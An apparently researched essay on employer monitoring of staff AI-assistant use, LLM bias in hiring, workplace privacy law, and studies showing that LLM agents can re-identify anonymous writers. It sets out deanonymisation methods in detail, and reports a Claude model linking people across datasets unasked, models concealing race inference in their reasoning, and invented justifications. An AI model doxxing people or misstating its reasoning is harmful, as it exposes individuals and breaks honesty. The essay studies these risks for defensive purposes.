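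The best figures on how common this is come from surveys of union organisers, who reported electronic surveillance in 14 percent of union elections in 1999 and 32 percent in 2021, or 36 percent where the employer campaigned against the union. Organisers may miss covert monitoring or suspect monitoring that isn't there, so the trend is more informative than the exact figures. The surveys also predate workplace assistants. Frerick and colleagues cite an estimate that over two-thirds of American workers are now electronically monitored in at least one way, but this figure includes tools that only track hours or output.

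Data collected for one employer can reach other companies. *Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data* (2026) examined nine widely used monitoring products and found that all nine sent workers' identifying information and data about their online activities to third parties. Bussewitz (2026), in *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know*, reports that the recipients included hundreds of data brokers and technology companies.

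### Hiring and the dialect experiment

Employers also use language models to screen applicants, and a model can disfavour a group even when nobody has mentioned it. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues demonstrated this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, published in Nature in 2024. They took about 2,000 tweets in African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, and paired each with a version in standard American English that meant the same thing. Without mentioning race, they gave a language model one version or the other, asked what job the writer was likely to have, and compared the probabilities it gave each occupation.

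The models, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, linked the standard versions with jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist. They linked the African American English versions with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, or with entertainment. The strength of an occupation's link with the dialect accounted for about a fifth of the variation in prestige between occupations. In a second test, the models decided a hypothetical criminal case from a defendant's statement alone. They convicted 68.7 percent of speakers of African American English and 62.1 percent of speakers of standard English.

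When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, the newer models' answers were mostly favourable. Training with human feedback had improved the models' explicit statements about race but not their response to the dialect. An employer who checked a model by asking for its opinion of Black applicants would therefore have found nothing wrong. However, the models were guessing strangers' jobs from tweets, which differs from choosing between qualified applicants. Applicants also rarely write applications the way they tweet.

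Tests on later models also found bias based on indirect cues. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), Minh Duc Bui and colleagues compared sentences in seven regional dialects with standard German. Every model they tested was biased against dialect speakers, in both the adjectives it chose and the decisions it made. Naming the dialect made the bias worse, whereas Hofmann's team had found that naming race reduced it.

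In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks asked commercial and open models to screen CVs, adding realistic details such as a company's description of its culture. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models also inferred race from clues such as the college a candidate had attended, and their written reasoning showed no sign of this. An employer therefore cannot assume that removing names from applications hides race from a model, or predict which group the model will favour.

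Some screening targets dissent directly. Frerick and colleagues mention a product from the background-checking company HireRight that used applicants' social media to predict whether they would become whistleblowers.

### American labour and discrimination law

The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector workers the right to act together over pay and conditions, with or without a union. An employer may not spy on such activity or give the impression of doing so, but it may continue monitoring that it started earlier for another purpose. If Ruth's hospital already stored every Copilot prompt for security reasons, it could keep storing them during a union campaign but could not start searching them for union supporters.

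The law might protect Ruth even though she put her question to ChatGPT rather than to colleagues. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, held in *Parexel International* (2011) that an employer may not dismiss a worker to stop protected activity before it starts. An employer also may not punish someone it wrongly believes to be organising, so it could not defend itself by showing that its inference was wrong.

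Proving that a dismissal was illegal is the harder part. As Frerick and colleagues explain, a dismissed worker normally has to show that she engaged in protected activity, that the employer knew about it, and that hostility to that activity contributed to the dismissal. The employer can still win by showing that it would have dismissed her anyway. No federal law requires employers to tell workers what they monitor, so Ruth might never learn that somebody had searched her prompts. Steffens calls the penalties for illegal spying "laughably slight" and cites, for example, having to post a notice admitting the violation. However, a worker who proves that her dismissal was illegal can get her job and lost wages back.

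Discrimination law covers race, religion, sex, pregnancy, disability and age, among other traits. It does not generally cover political opinions in private employment, though some states protect them. An employer that infers from an employee's messages that she is pregnant, and denies her a promotion because of it, has broken the law just as if she had announced the pregnancy. Disability law also covers people whom an employer wrongly regards as disabled. Courts have disagreed about whether discrimination law likewise protects people whose race or religion an employer gets wrong.

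Discrimination law works less well when no human makes the inference. If a model marks down an applicant's dialect, the employer may not know, and there may be no intent to prove. The applicant can instead argue that the tool puts a group at a disadvantage and is not justified by the needs of the job, but that requires statistics on how the tool treated all applicants, which a rejected applicant seldom has. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases the lowest priority, although individuals can still bring them. Derek Mobley says that Workday's screening software rejected him for over 100 jobs. In May 2025 a court allowed him to pursue his age-discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants over 40, without deciding whether the software discriminated.

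### European rules at work

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives special protection to certain kinds of data, including trade-union membership, whatever the employer's motive for using them. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that this protection also covers data that reveals a protected fact indirectly, so a score for Ruth's likely support for a union would probably be covered. The employer could not easily rely on her consent, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their boss.

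In 2020 the Hamburg data-protection authority fined the clothing company H&M €35.3 million because managers had kept notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs and used them in employment decisions. The notes came largely from casual conversations, and dozens of managers could read them. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect the privacy of an engineer whose employer read his private messages on a work account. Under the ruling, courts must check, among other things, whether the employer gave clear warning of the monitoring and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

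Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has also banned systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission reads the exception narrowly and does not accept general monitoring for stress or burnout. But the act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or typing rhythm, and the Commission's guidelines exclude inference from the words of a text. The ban therefore stops an employer from using AI to detect anger in Ruth's voice but not in what she writes to an assistant, although the GDPR would still apply.

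### Employers' reasons for monitoring

Employers have legitimate reasons to keep and sometimes read these records. Staff paste confidential files into assistants, colleagues harass each other, and courts and financial regulators require companies to preserve communications. For these purposes, employers need much less information about individuals than the tools can provide.

To stop leaks, software can check a prompt for patient records or card numbers and block it before it leaves the device, without building a profile of the sender. Clear rules also help. 中国之声's *员工使用AI辅助办公遭辞退，法院判了！* (2026), a report from Chinese state radio, describes an insurer that dismissed an in-house lawyer for uploading an audit spreadsheet to an outside AI tool. A Beijing court reinstated her. Her managers had recommended the tool, the company had no rule against it, and it could not show that anything had leaked.

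Employers need the names of the people involved in a harassment case, but only after a complaint or a flagged message. Microsoft's tool for screening messages replaces usernames with pseudonyms by default, so reviewers can judge the text before they learn who wrote it. Employers with a legal duty to preserve records must store them and search them when a case arises, but that duty doesn't require them to continuously analyze who is unhappy.

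The best argument for profiling individual employees is that it could help detect deliberate theft. One large download may be normal, and only a pattern over several weeks may reveal that an employee is copying a customer database. The "Leavers" classifier relied on a version of this argument, since people about to resign have more reason to take data. But most people who plan to leave steal nothing, and an employer can watch for unusual downloads without knowing who is looking for another job. Even if an employer does use profiles to catch theft, they do not need to include a worker's pregnancy, heart medication or view of unions.

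## Why leaving out one's name may not keep one anonymous

If Ruth never types her own name, whether she is anonymous depends on who reads what she writes. OpenAI has her account, email address and card details, so it knows whose questions it is storing. A contractor who rates ChatGPT's replies sees her conversation without a username. A researcher with a published collection of chats, or a lawyer who receives logs in a lawsuit, might also see it without one. If she posts the same question on Reddit under an invented name, anyone can read it, but only Reddit has the details of the account that posted it.

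Someone who has only a text with no name on it must work out who wrote it or whom it describes. Linking the text to that person is called re-identification.

### Hiding from the provider

Anonymising proxies offer to hide users from the AI company. They forward a person's messages to a company such as OpenAI without the person's name, IP address or payment details. But the company still receives the text, and may hold older conversations that the same person had under their own account.

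Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tested whether a company could work out who wrote an anonymous conversation by comparing it with conversations from known users. They used over 175,000 real conversations from two public collections, WildChat (general chats with OpenAI's models) and SWE-Chat (programmers working with coding assistants). They treated the most recent quarter of each collection as anonymous and the rest as known. Software then matched each anonymous conversation to the user whose known conversation was most similar.

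The researchers allowed the software to wrongly match up to 10 percent of the users who had no earlier conversations on file. Among users who did have them, the software at that setting correctly matched at least one conversation for roughly 50 to 75 percent of the programmers and up to 10 percent of the WildChat users.

The result for programmers comes from only about 30 people, and programmers often return to the same project. The WildChat result is weaker than it sounds, because if half of a proxy's customers had earlier accounts, the company would wrongly match about as many people as it correctly matched. Still, random guessing would have found at most 1 percent, and users wrote 45 words or fewer in half of the WildChat conversations.

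Rewriting the messages to remove personal details and writing habits made little difference, probably because a single revealing conversation is enough to expose someone. The software could also group anonymous conversations by author without knowing who the author was, though it made some errors. A company could therefore start building a profile and look for the name later.

### How ordinary facts single out a person

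People reveal who they are in text through facts about their lives and their writing style. Each fact rules out everyone who doesn't match it. To use invented figures, suppose 2,000 people do payroll for hospitals in Ohio. Perhaps 50 of them are 41 years old, five of those take heart medication, and one of the five has a sister with an immigration case. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that ZIP code, date of birth and gender alone are enough to uniquely identify 87 percent of Americans.

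To name that one person, a searcher also needs a second record, such as a staff directory, LinkedIn page or local news story, that contains both the name and some of the same facts. Finding that record used to take skill and patience. In 2006 the internet company AOL published users' search histories with numbers in place of names, and reporters soon tracked down one user by hand.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave some of the same search histories to an AI agent, a language model that can carry out a series of steps, such as web searches, by itself. They excluded people who had searched for their own names, then chose 40 histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. The agent named 10 people whose identities the researchers confirmed from public records. Because the researchers had picked histories that looked identifiable,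 one in four is far too high an estimate for search users in general. The researchers also correctly named one person from anonymised ChatGPT logs.

An agent may identify someone even when nobody has asked it to. In a separate test with artificial records, Ko and colleagues asked a Claude model only for an ordinary analysis of two datasets, and it linked the right person across them in 16 of 20 cases.

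### The Hacker News and Reddit experiments

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried re-identification on a larger scale. They began with Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and found 338 users whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the correct identities were known. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, web addresses and usernames. An agent then searched the web for the person described.

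The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Its recall was 67 percent and its precision was 90 percent. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars, and the same work might take a human investigator hours.

A second experiment went in the opposite direction, from a known person to their pseudonymous account. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person among about 89,000 Hacker News users, in four stages:

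- A model extracts the revealing facts from everything each person has written.
- Software compares these summaries and draws up a shortlist of the most similar accounts.
- A more capable model reads the shortlist and picks the best match, or none.
- The system rates its confidence in each match and discards those below a chosen threshold.

With the threshold set for 99 percent precision, the system found the accounts of 45.1 percent of the people. Shortlisting without the later reasoning found 4.4 percent, and an older method found 0.1 percent, or about one person. The researchers had adapted the older method from a 2008 attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. It needs tidy lists of attributes, whereas a language model can use a passing remark about a former employer.

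The researchers split Reddit accounts in two and had the system match the halves. In one test, the halves came from different film forums. At 90 percent precision, the system matched 3 percent of the users who had mentioned a single film in both halves, but 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. Each extra post under a pseudonym therefore adds to the risk of being identified, even if it is only about films.

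These test profiles were easier to identify than real pseudonyms. People who link to LinkedIn from their profile are not hiding, so they write freely about their employers, cities and projects, and much of that remained after the researchers removed the links. A whistleblower would probably have left out more. Every LinkedIn user in the second experiment also had a matching account to find. Two halves of one Reddit account are also more alike than a person's main and secret accounts.

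Lermen and colleagues accept that recall may be lower in real use, but argue that the system should be no more likely to make a wrong guess about an ordinary user. Even if they are right, the base-rate problem remains when few of the people searched for have an account to find. They estimate that a version of their system could find 9 percent of matchable Reddit users at 90 percent precision even if only one user in 10,000 had a match. That would require the system to wrongly match only about one in a million of the users who had no match. The test included 5,000 such users, far too few to measure a rate that low.

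### Anonymous interviews with an AI

In December 2025, Anthropic published interviews that resemble chatbot logs. An AI interviewer had asked 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, how they used AI at work, and Anthropic had removed some identifying details. Within weeks, Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, reported finding 24 scientists who discussed specific published work and matching six of them to the publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Some of the publications were theses, which identify the scientist because they have one author, while a match to a paper with several authors only narrows the search.

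Lermen and colleagues later ran their agent on 33 of the scientists and judged that it had named nine correctly and two incorrectly. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the right answers, so both teams had to check their matches by hand.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, searched all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4 percent) that held up when they repeated the search. They identified scientists more often than other professionals, mostly through academic websites. Most people's daily work leaves no comparable public record.

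The 43 people may have had good reason to want anonymity. Li notes that some of the scientists criticised colleagues, doubted their own technical skills or described uses of AI that their institutions might forbid. The interviewer drew out the details that exposed them by asking each scientist to describe a recent project and then asking follow-up questions, which ordinary assistants also ask.

In its reply to Li, Anthropic said that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, and described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interviewer had told participants from the general workforce that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed to you". Participants who heard that could easily have expected more protection than a courtesy provides.

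### AgentDoxx

Wen and Li built AgentDoxx in October 2026 to test re-identification against known answers. They started with 822 real people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people take questions about their jobs and lives. They collected facts from web pages these people had linked to, and had a model write an interview with each person in the style of Anthropic's interviews, leaving out the person's name. Human readers could not tell these interviews from real ones. The researchers then asked 15 AI systems, some of which were the same model with different settings, to identify the interviewees. They kept r/IAmA out of the search results.

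The best five systems gave the right name for 47.0 to 48.3 percent of the interviews. A system could offer several names, and one correct name counted as a success, so a typical guess was much less reliable. But when the six strongest systems rated a name as high-confidence, it was right 89 to 97 percent of the time. A searcher could therefore keep only the high-confidence names and expect most of them to be right.

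Much of the success came from web search, but three models without it still identified between 15 and 28 percent of the interviewees from what they had learned in training. When two of these models could search, they already had the right name in about half of their successes and used the web to confirm it. The hardest part was finding the right page. Once a person's name appeared in the search results, the systems identified them 91 percent of the time, but even the best system found the name for only 53 percent of interviews.

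Wen and Li then tested defences on 143 interviews that at least one system had already identified:

| Defence | Interviews identified, average across 12 systems |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Masking names and places | 62.0% |
| Masking names and places, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| Deleting passages that a specially trained model marked as revealing | 35.1% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 34.2% |
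| Instructing the system not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

Companies and researchers often mask names and places before they share text. After masking, at least one system identified the interviewee in 85.3 percent of the sample. Masking software looks for proper names, but a job, a project and a span of years can identify someone even when described in ordinary words. The memory summaries that ChatGPT's contractors see could expose users in the same way.

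False details kept every system from naming the right person in 44 of the 143 interviews. In others, some systems detected the contradictions but treated them as transcription errors and still named the right person. Instructing the systems to protect privacy had the largest average effect, but someone trying to identify a person has no reason to give that instruction. It also didn't reliably stop the systems from finding the name, which their searches had already turned up in 37 percent of the cases where they withheld it.

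AgentDoxx does not show that an AI can name half of all chatbot users, because its interviewees had sought publicity and the researchers wrote the interviews from facts they knew to be online. Of the 822 interviewees, 350 were journalists, filmmakers or company heads. Even among the 822, the systems confidently and correctly identified about half of the professors but only 6 percent of the actors. The 3.4 percent rate from the real interviews is a better guide for working professionals, though it may be too low, because Wen and Li used a smaller model for those interviews and counted only matches they could reproduce.

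### Recognising an author by style

Even if Ruth removed every revealing fact from her questions, her choice of words, punctuation and sentence rhythm would remain. Scholars have long used statistics on such habits to work out who wrote disputed texts, but they usually needed long passages. Hicke tested language models on literary novels and found that the models could identify the characteristics of much shorter passages than researchers had thought feasible.

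In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude Opus 4.7, a new Anthropic model, had named her as the most likely author of 125 words she gave it from an unpublished column about a Ukrainian television series. ChatGPT and Gemini guessed other writers. Claude also identified her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier.

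To check that Claude was not reading her name from her account, Piper used a private mode with memory off, had a friend repeat the test on his own computer, and accessed the model another way. She got the same result each time. Claude's explanations were less impressive. It justified one answer by claiming that people in effective altruism, a movement Piper is associated with, famously love the film she had reviewed. She doubts this is true. She suspects that the model picks up on habits of style it cannot describe, then invents a reason.

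Other writers got similar results. According to FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026), Claude needed 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel to name the columnist Megan McArdle, and fewer of her eulogy for her mother. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Claude also identified the Semafor writer Tom Chivers from part of his 2019 book. This is weaker evidence because the book may have been in Claude's training data.

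Claude failed to identify Piper's friends who had published little under their own names. It sometimes named Piper or another mutual friend instead, perhaps because friends pick up each other's writing habits. One of Piper's readers suggested that Claude names her too readily because she is known for asking models to guess authors. Her own tests cannot rule this out, but it would not explain McArdle's results.

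Mills argues in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* that Claude was recognising well-known writers with distinctive styles, and that most people have little to fear. He had blogged under his own name for over ten years, but Claude could not identify him even from a full post that accidentally included his blog's title. In the online discussion *Claude doesn't know who you are*, testers of the later Opus 4.8 reported inconsistent results, and one found it worse than Opus 4.7 on a small set of samples.

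### Tests on newer models

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) ran thousands of tests in which they gave current models a single text and no access to the web. The texts included 15,136 anonymous peer reviews written for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55 percent of them. For recent Reddit comments, it gave the right username 31 percent of the time, nearly twice the rate of Opus 5.5, a model less than two months older. A username may be a pseudonym, so a searcher might still have to find the person behind it.

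The models could identify reviewers from content as well as style, because reviewers discuss their specialities and sometimes cite their own papers. In a separate set of published reviews, Fable 5.2 named 80 percent of the reviewers who cited their own work and 17 percent of those who did not. To test how well a topic alone identifies an author, the researchers gave Opus 5.5 only the keywords of a new paper and asked it to name two people who worked on that topic. It named one of the paper's authors 12 percent of the time. When it read the full text and guessed who wrote it, it was right 76 percent of the time.

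The results largely support Mills. Fable 5.2 identified 69 percent of comments by people who had posted over 500 times in the same forum in the past year, but only 2 percent of those by people who had not posted there. It identified every story by authors with more than 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, a book-review site, and 4 percent of stories by authors with no profile there. The researchers also asked the models to report their familiarity with particular names. When Fable 5.2 reported no familiarity with a reviewer, it never identified that person's reviews.

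Piper predicted that within a year or two, a company could learn who wrote an anonymous review of it on the job site Glassdoor by pasting the text into an AI. Eight months later, an AI still could not identify a former employee who had published nothing, at least from the text alone. But the group at risk is growing. When Fable 5.2 reasoned more, its success rate in identifying 19 Reddit users it had little information about rose from 8 to 44 percent. Its confidence estimates were also cautious. When it gave its confidence as 25 percent or more, it was right 87 percent of the time.

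Asking an AI to paraphrase the text gave partial protection. Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 17 percent of the original Reddit comments and 10 percent of the paraphrased ones. For a smaller set of private reviews, paraphrasing lowered the rate from about 41 to 15 percent. Deleting old posts does not help against models that have already learned from them. The companies' safeguards did little, since the Claude models refused under 2 percent of the requests and the others refused even fewer.

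A model that can recognise a writer can sometimes also imitate them. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write comments in the style of Reddit users, then asked it who had written them. It attributed at least one imitation to the real person for 45 percent of the users it knew well and had recognised from real comments. Someone could therefore forge a comment that an AI would attribute to a known critic, and an investigator who relied on the AI would accuse the wrong person.

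A list of suspects makes it easier to identify an anonymous writer. When the researchers gave Fable 5.2 the public list of 3,672 ICML reviewers, its success rate on a sample of the reviews rose from 55 to 76 percent, although the list omitted some of the true authors. The hospital where Ruth works would have a much shorter list if someone anonymously criticised its payroll office. No model is likely to know her writing from the web, but the hospital has years of her emails and could compare them with the complaint, much as Pham and colleagues compared anonymous chats with older ones. Nobody has tested how well this works in an office of a dozen people.

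## Silence, false opinions and deletion as ways of hiding one's views

Even if Ruth cannot hide her identity, she can try to hide her views on unions. She could avoid the subject, claim to oppose unions, mix her real questions with decoys, word her questions impersonally, or delete them afterwards.

### Saying nothing

If Ruth never asks an assistant about unions, nobody can obtain the question with a warrant or find it on her work laptop. Stating false opinions or deleting messages leaves some text behind, at least for a while.

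But if Ruth avoids one subject, everything else she writes still contains clues to her views. GPT-4o could usually infer Reddit users' party from their comments in non-political forums, and Ruth's log would still contain her questions about overtime and her sister's immigration case. If a colleague asks ChatGPT to plan a union meeting and lists Ruth among the guests, her name also enters a log that she cannot see or delete.

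*Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (James Bagrow, Xipei Liu and Lewis Mitchell, 2019) estimated how well anyone could predict a Twitter user's next words from earlier posts, either the user's own or those of their contacts. Posts by eight or nine contacts held about as much predictive information as the user's own. The study estimated a theoretical limit on predicting words and did not test whether opinions could be guessed. A searcher would also first have to learn who the person's contacts are.

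Silence is a clue to dissent when dissenters keep quiet more often than other people. Suppose 10 percent of the hospital's staff support the union, and 60 percent of supporters never mention workplace politics to an assistant, compared with 30 percent of everyone else. A silent employee then has an 18 percent chance of being a supporter, up from 10 percent for staff overall. If only 5 percent of the others kept quiet, the chance would be 57 percent. If both groups were equally quiet, it would stay at 10 percent. Sudden silence may be more revealing than habitual silence, for instance if Ruth stopped asking about unions on the day the hospital announced that it would monitor chats.

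If Ruth stays silent, she also loses the answers she wanted. Kaneko and colleagues tested close to perfect discretion by having software discard any message that stated one of their simulated users' traits or helped to narrow it down. The user then had to write another. The record revealed much less, but the assistant's replies lost most of the quality that memory had added and scored about as well as those of an assistant without memory. A milder filter, which blocked only direct statements, preserved more of the quality, but the assistant with memory still built up a more revealing record than the one without.

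### How caution fades

Real users have no filter to stop them from revealing private information, and they may become less careful as a conversation goes on. In *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues analysed 100,342 conversations with ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini that users had shared through public links. A language model found private information in about 8 percent of them, and in 20 percent of the 2,036 longest.

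The researchers then looked at where disclosures occurred in the 407 long conversations that contained any. They divided each user's messages into four equal parts. The first three parts contained 12.6, 12.1 and 15.3 percent of the 1,182 disclosures, and the last contained 60 percent.

The researchers suggest that users gradually become less aware of privacy. That explanation fits only partly, because a gradual loss of caution should produce a gradual rise in disclosures, and they stayed nearly level before jumping at the end. Some users may have finished a task by adding real details, such as a name and address for a letter they had spent an hour drafting. A few very long conversations could also account for many of the disclosures. The model agreed with human experts on 77.5 percent of a sample of 200 conversations and missed nearly a third of those with private information. The researchers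 also left out political opinions and religion, because people usually reveal them indirectly and judging such cases is subjective. The study is therefore evidence that people disclose names, places and health details in long chats, but not that they gradually reveal their political opinions.

In the memory experiment by Kaneko and colleagues, users revealed more about themselves to an assistant with memory, but only after it had replied. Users stated a trait outright in about 21 percent of their opening messages, whether or not the assistant had memory. They did so in 18.5 percent of later messages with memory and 12.1 percent without. More than a third of replies from the assistant with memory brought up something from an earlier conversation, and when users confirmed it, the assistant stored the confirmation too.

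To test whether this process reinforces itself, the researchers removed references to certain traits from the assistant's replies for ten conversations. Later disclosures of those traits fell by about twice as much as the effect on the next message alone would predict. Telling the assistant not to state or assume anything about the user's traits unless the user raised them reduced what could be learned from the record to about the level without memory, and the replies remained just as helpful. This remedy is far easier than asking users to watch every word, but the company has to adopt it. The result also comes from simulated users, who may be more talkative or more compliant than real ones.

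### Professing the approved view

Ruth could falsely tell the assistant that she opposes unions. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argues that people deciding what to say in public weigh how others will reward or punish them, how unpleasant it is to suppress a sincere opinion, and how much their words will affect the outcome, which is usually very little because a single voice seldom changes anything.

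Each person who gives in makes the approved view look more popular, which increases the pressure on everyone else. The process can also reverse. People differ in how much open opposition they need to see before they join it, so a small protest may draw in a few more people, who then draw in others. Kuran used this idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including the dissidents.

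One of his examples, taken from the Czech dissident Václav Havel, is a greengrocer who puts a Communist slogan in his shop window. The sign takes little effort, and the greengrocer can stop pretending when he goes home. But people use their assistants at home too, so if Ruth wants to deceive whoever may read her log, she has to keep pretending even there.

A single false statement might still hide Ruth's views. In Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's experiment, ChatGPT recorded the opinions of invented personas as sincere, so a program that searched only for stated views would probably accept Ruth's statement too. The statement might also satisfy an official who reads a few of her messages.

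Keeping up the pretence for years would be much harder, because Ruth mostly needs practical help from an assistant. She may want to know how much notice the hospital must give before it cuts shifts, whether union dues reduce her taxable pay, or how to word a letter that several colleagues can sign. A committed opponent of unions would seldom ask all of these. Someone who read the whole log could give the questions more weight than the slogan, and might take the contradiction as a sign that she was hiding something. Ruth could invent a cover story for each question, but she would have to remember them all, and they wouldn't disguise her writing style.

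The pretence would also make the assistant less useful. In the same experiment, ChatGPT's answers leaned towards each persona's politics, so Ruth might get advice suited to the views she pretends to hold. There is no good evidence on how long people can keep up a false persona with an assistant. Such logs would also mislead a government that used them to measure its own popularity, a danger for rulers that Kuran describes.

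### Adding misleading queries

In *Obfuscation* (2015), Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum defend a different kind of deception, adding ambiguous or false data to make the true data harder to use. Aircrews in the Second World War did this by dropping strips of foil that filled enemy radar screens with false echoes. TrackMeNot, a browser extension that Nissenbaum developed with Daniel Howe, sends random searches to hide the user's real ones.

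Brunton and Nissenbaum argue that people often cannot refuse to give up data, because they need the services that collect it. People also seldom know who will use their data or how, while the collector knows a great deal about them. Even people with little power can use obfuscation, since it requires neither the company's permission nor a new law. Brunton and Nissenbaum take seriously the objections that it is dishonest, wastes resources and takes advantage of users who supply accurate data. They judge each case on factors including what the person is trying to achieve and whether the collector has a fair claim to the truth. They do not promise lasting protection, but they consider buying time worthwhile.

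Decoys work best when many people use them. In an earlier example, 30 percent of union supporters and 20 percent of other employees asked about overtime rules in a given month, so asking raised the chance that an employee was a supporter from 10 to about 14 percent. Suppose half of those who would not have asked now send the question as a decoy. Then 65 percent of supporters and 60 percent of the others ask it, and the chance rises only to 10.7 percent for anyone who asks, including employees who send no decoys.

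Decoys work only if the searcher cannot tell them from real questions. Sai Teja Peddinti and Nitesh Saxena (2010) tested TrackMeNot against real search histories and found that standard machine-learning software could identify about half of a user's genuine searches while mistaking almost none of the decoys for real ones. Conversations are harder to fake than searches. Ruth's real question about dismissal led to two follow-ups and the names of two colleagues, and a convincing decoy would need similar detail. A language model could write such a decoy, but another might detect that it was invented.

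Decoys do not protect against a search for a specific act. If police ask for every account that asked about the route of a march, Ruth's account will appear in the results however many questions she has asked about gardening. A decoy could also put her in results where she does not belong, and one about violence could lead the company to review her account. Her assistant may also save the decoys in its memory and start giving advice about interests she does not have.

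### Rewording questions

A more modest approach is to ask the real question without the personal details. Dash and colleagues built a tool for this, called Attribution Shield, as part of their study of ChatGPT's memory. It warns users about what a question may reveal and suggests another version. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

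The researchers report that over 94 percent of the reworded questions prevented attribution to the user, based on a small test of their own tool. They took about 36 questions that had caused ChatGPT to save a memory and asked GPT-4o whether the original or the reworded version was more private, meaning that it attributed less to the user's own actions. GPT-4o chose the reworded version 94.4 percent of the time for one form of the tool and every time for another. With so few questions, two different verdicts would change the result by over five percentage points. GPT-4o had also written the reworded examples used to train the tool, so it may have favoured that style. Two of the researchers checked the questions themselves and came to similar conclusions.

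The test measured only whether the wording was less personal, not whether ChatGPT would stop saving memories or whether someone with the log could still guess the truth. The question about cannabis remains in the user's account, and many readers would assume the user smokes it. Ruth's first question, whether a hospital can dismiss staff for discussing a union, was already impersonal, yet it is one of the most revealing things in her log.

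Rewording is probably most useful for removing details that the assistant doesn't need, such as the names of Ruth's colleagues. In the tool's tests, ChatGPT's answers to the reworded questions were usually close to its original answers, and the authors judged that about nine in ten remained as useful. Rewording does more harm when the answer depends on personal details, because a question about palpitations is of little use without the medication and the dose. Kaneko and colleagues also tried software that anonymised each of a user's messages, and it removed nearly all of the continuity that memory had provided. The rewriting tool must read the original question, so it protects users from the provider only if it runs somewhere the provider cannot see.

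### Temporary chats and deletion

A temporary chat keeps a conversation out of the user's visible history and out of memory. This would hide the conversation from a relative who opens Ruth's laptop later, and stop one question from shaping the assistant's replies for months. But she would have to explain her situation again each time. The company still receives the text and normally stores it for a limited period.

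Users can delete chats to hide views they have already shared with an assistant. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), a deleted chat disappears from the user's account immediately and from the company's systems within 30 days, unless OpenAI has to keep it for legal or security reasons. Under ChatGPT's older memory system, a saved note remained after the user deleted the chat it came from, so users had to delete both to remove the information.

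Deletion can also harm the person who does it. If the hospital dismissed Ruth, her old chats might help show when she learned about her rights and what her managers had told her. American courts can penalise people who destroy relevant evidence once they expect a lawsuit.

### *The New York Times* v. *OpenAI*

The legal exception to deletion affected a very large number of users in 2025. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build AI systems, and other publishers and authors brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs to search for copied text.

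In January 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in Manhattan, refused to make OpenAI preserve all its logs, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that users expected deletion and privacy laws required it, and did not say whether it would do what she suggested. On May 13 she ordered the company to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

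The order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, but not to OpenAI's Enterprise and education customers or to businesses whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing their data. It also covered temporary chats, as the software developer Simon Willison pointed out. For over four months, when ordinary users deleted a conversation, it disappeared from their accounts but OpenAI kept a copy in a separate system. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could open these copies.

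OpenAI appealed to Sidney Stein, the district judge, and lost. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they are infringing copyright. He was deciding what evidence to preserve and accused no particular user. But an investigator could reason the same way about one person and treat a deleted conversation about a protest as a sign of guilt.

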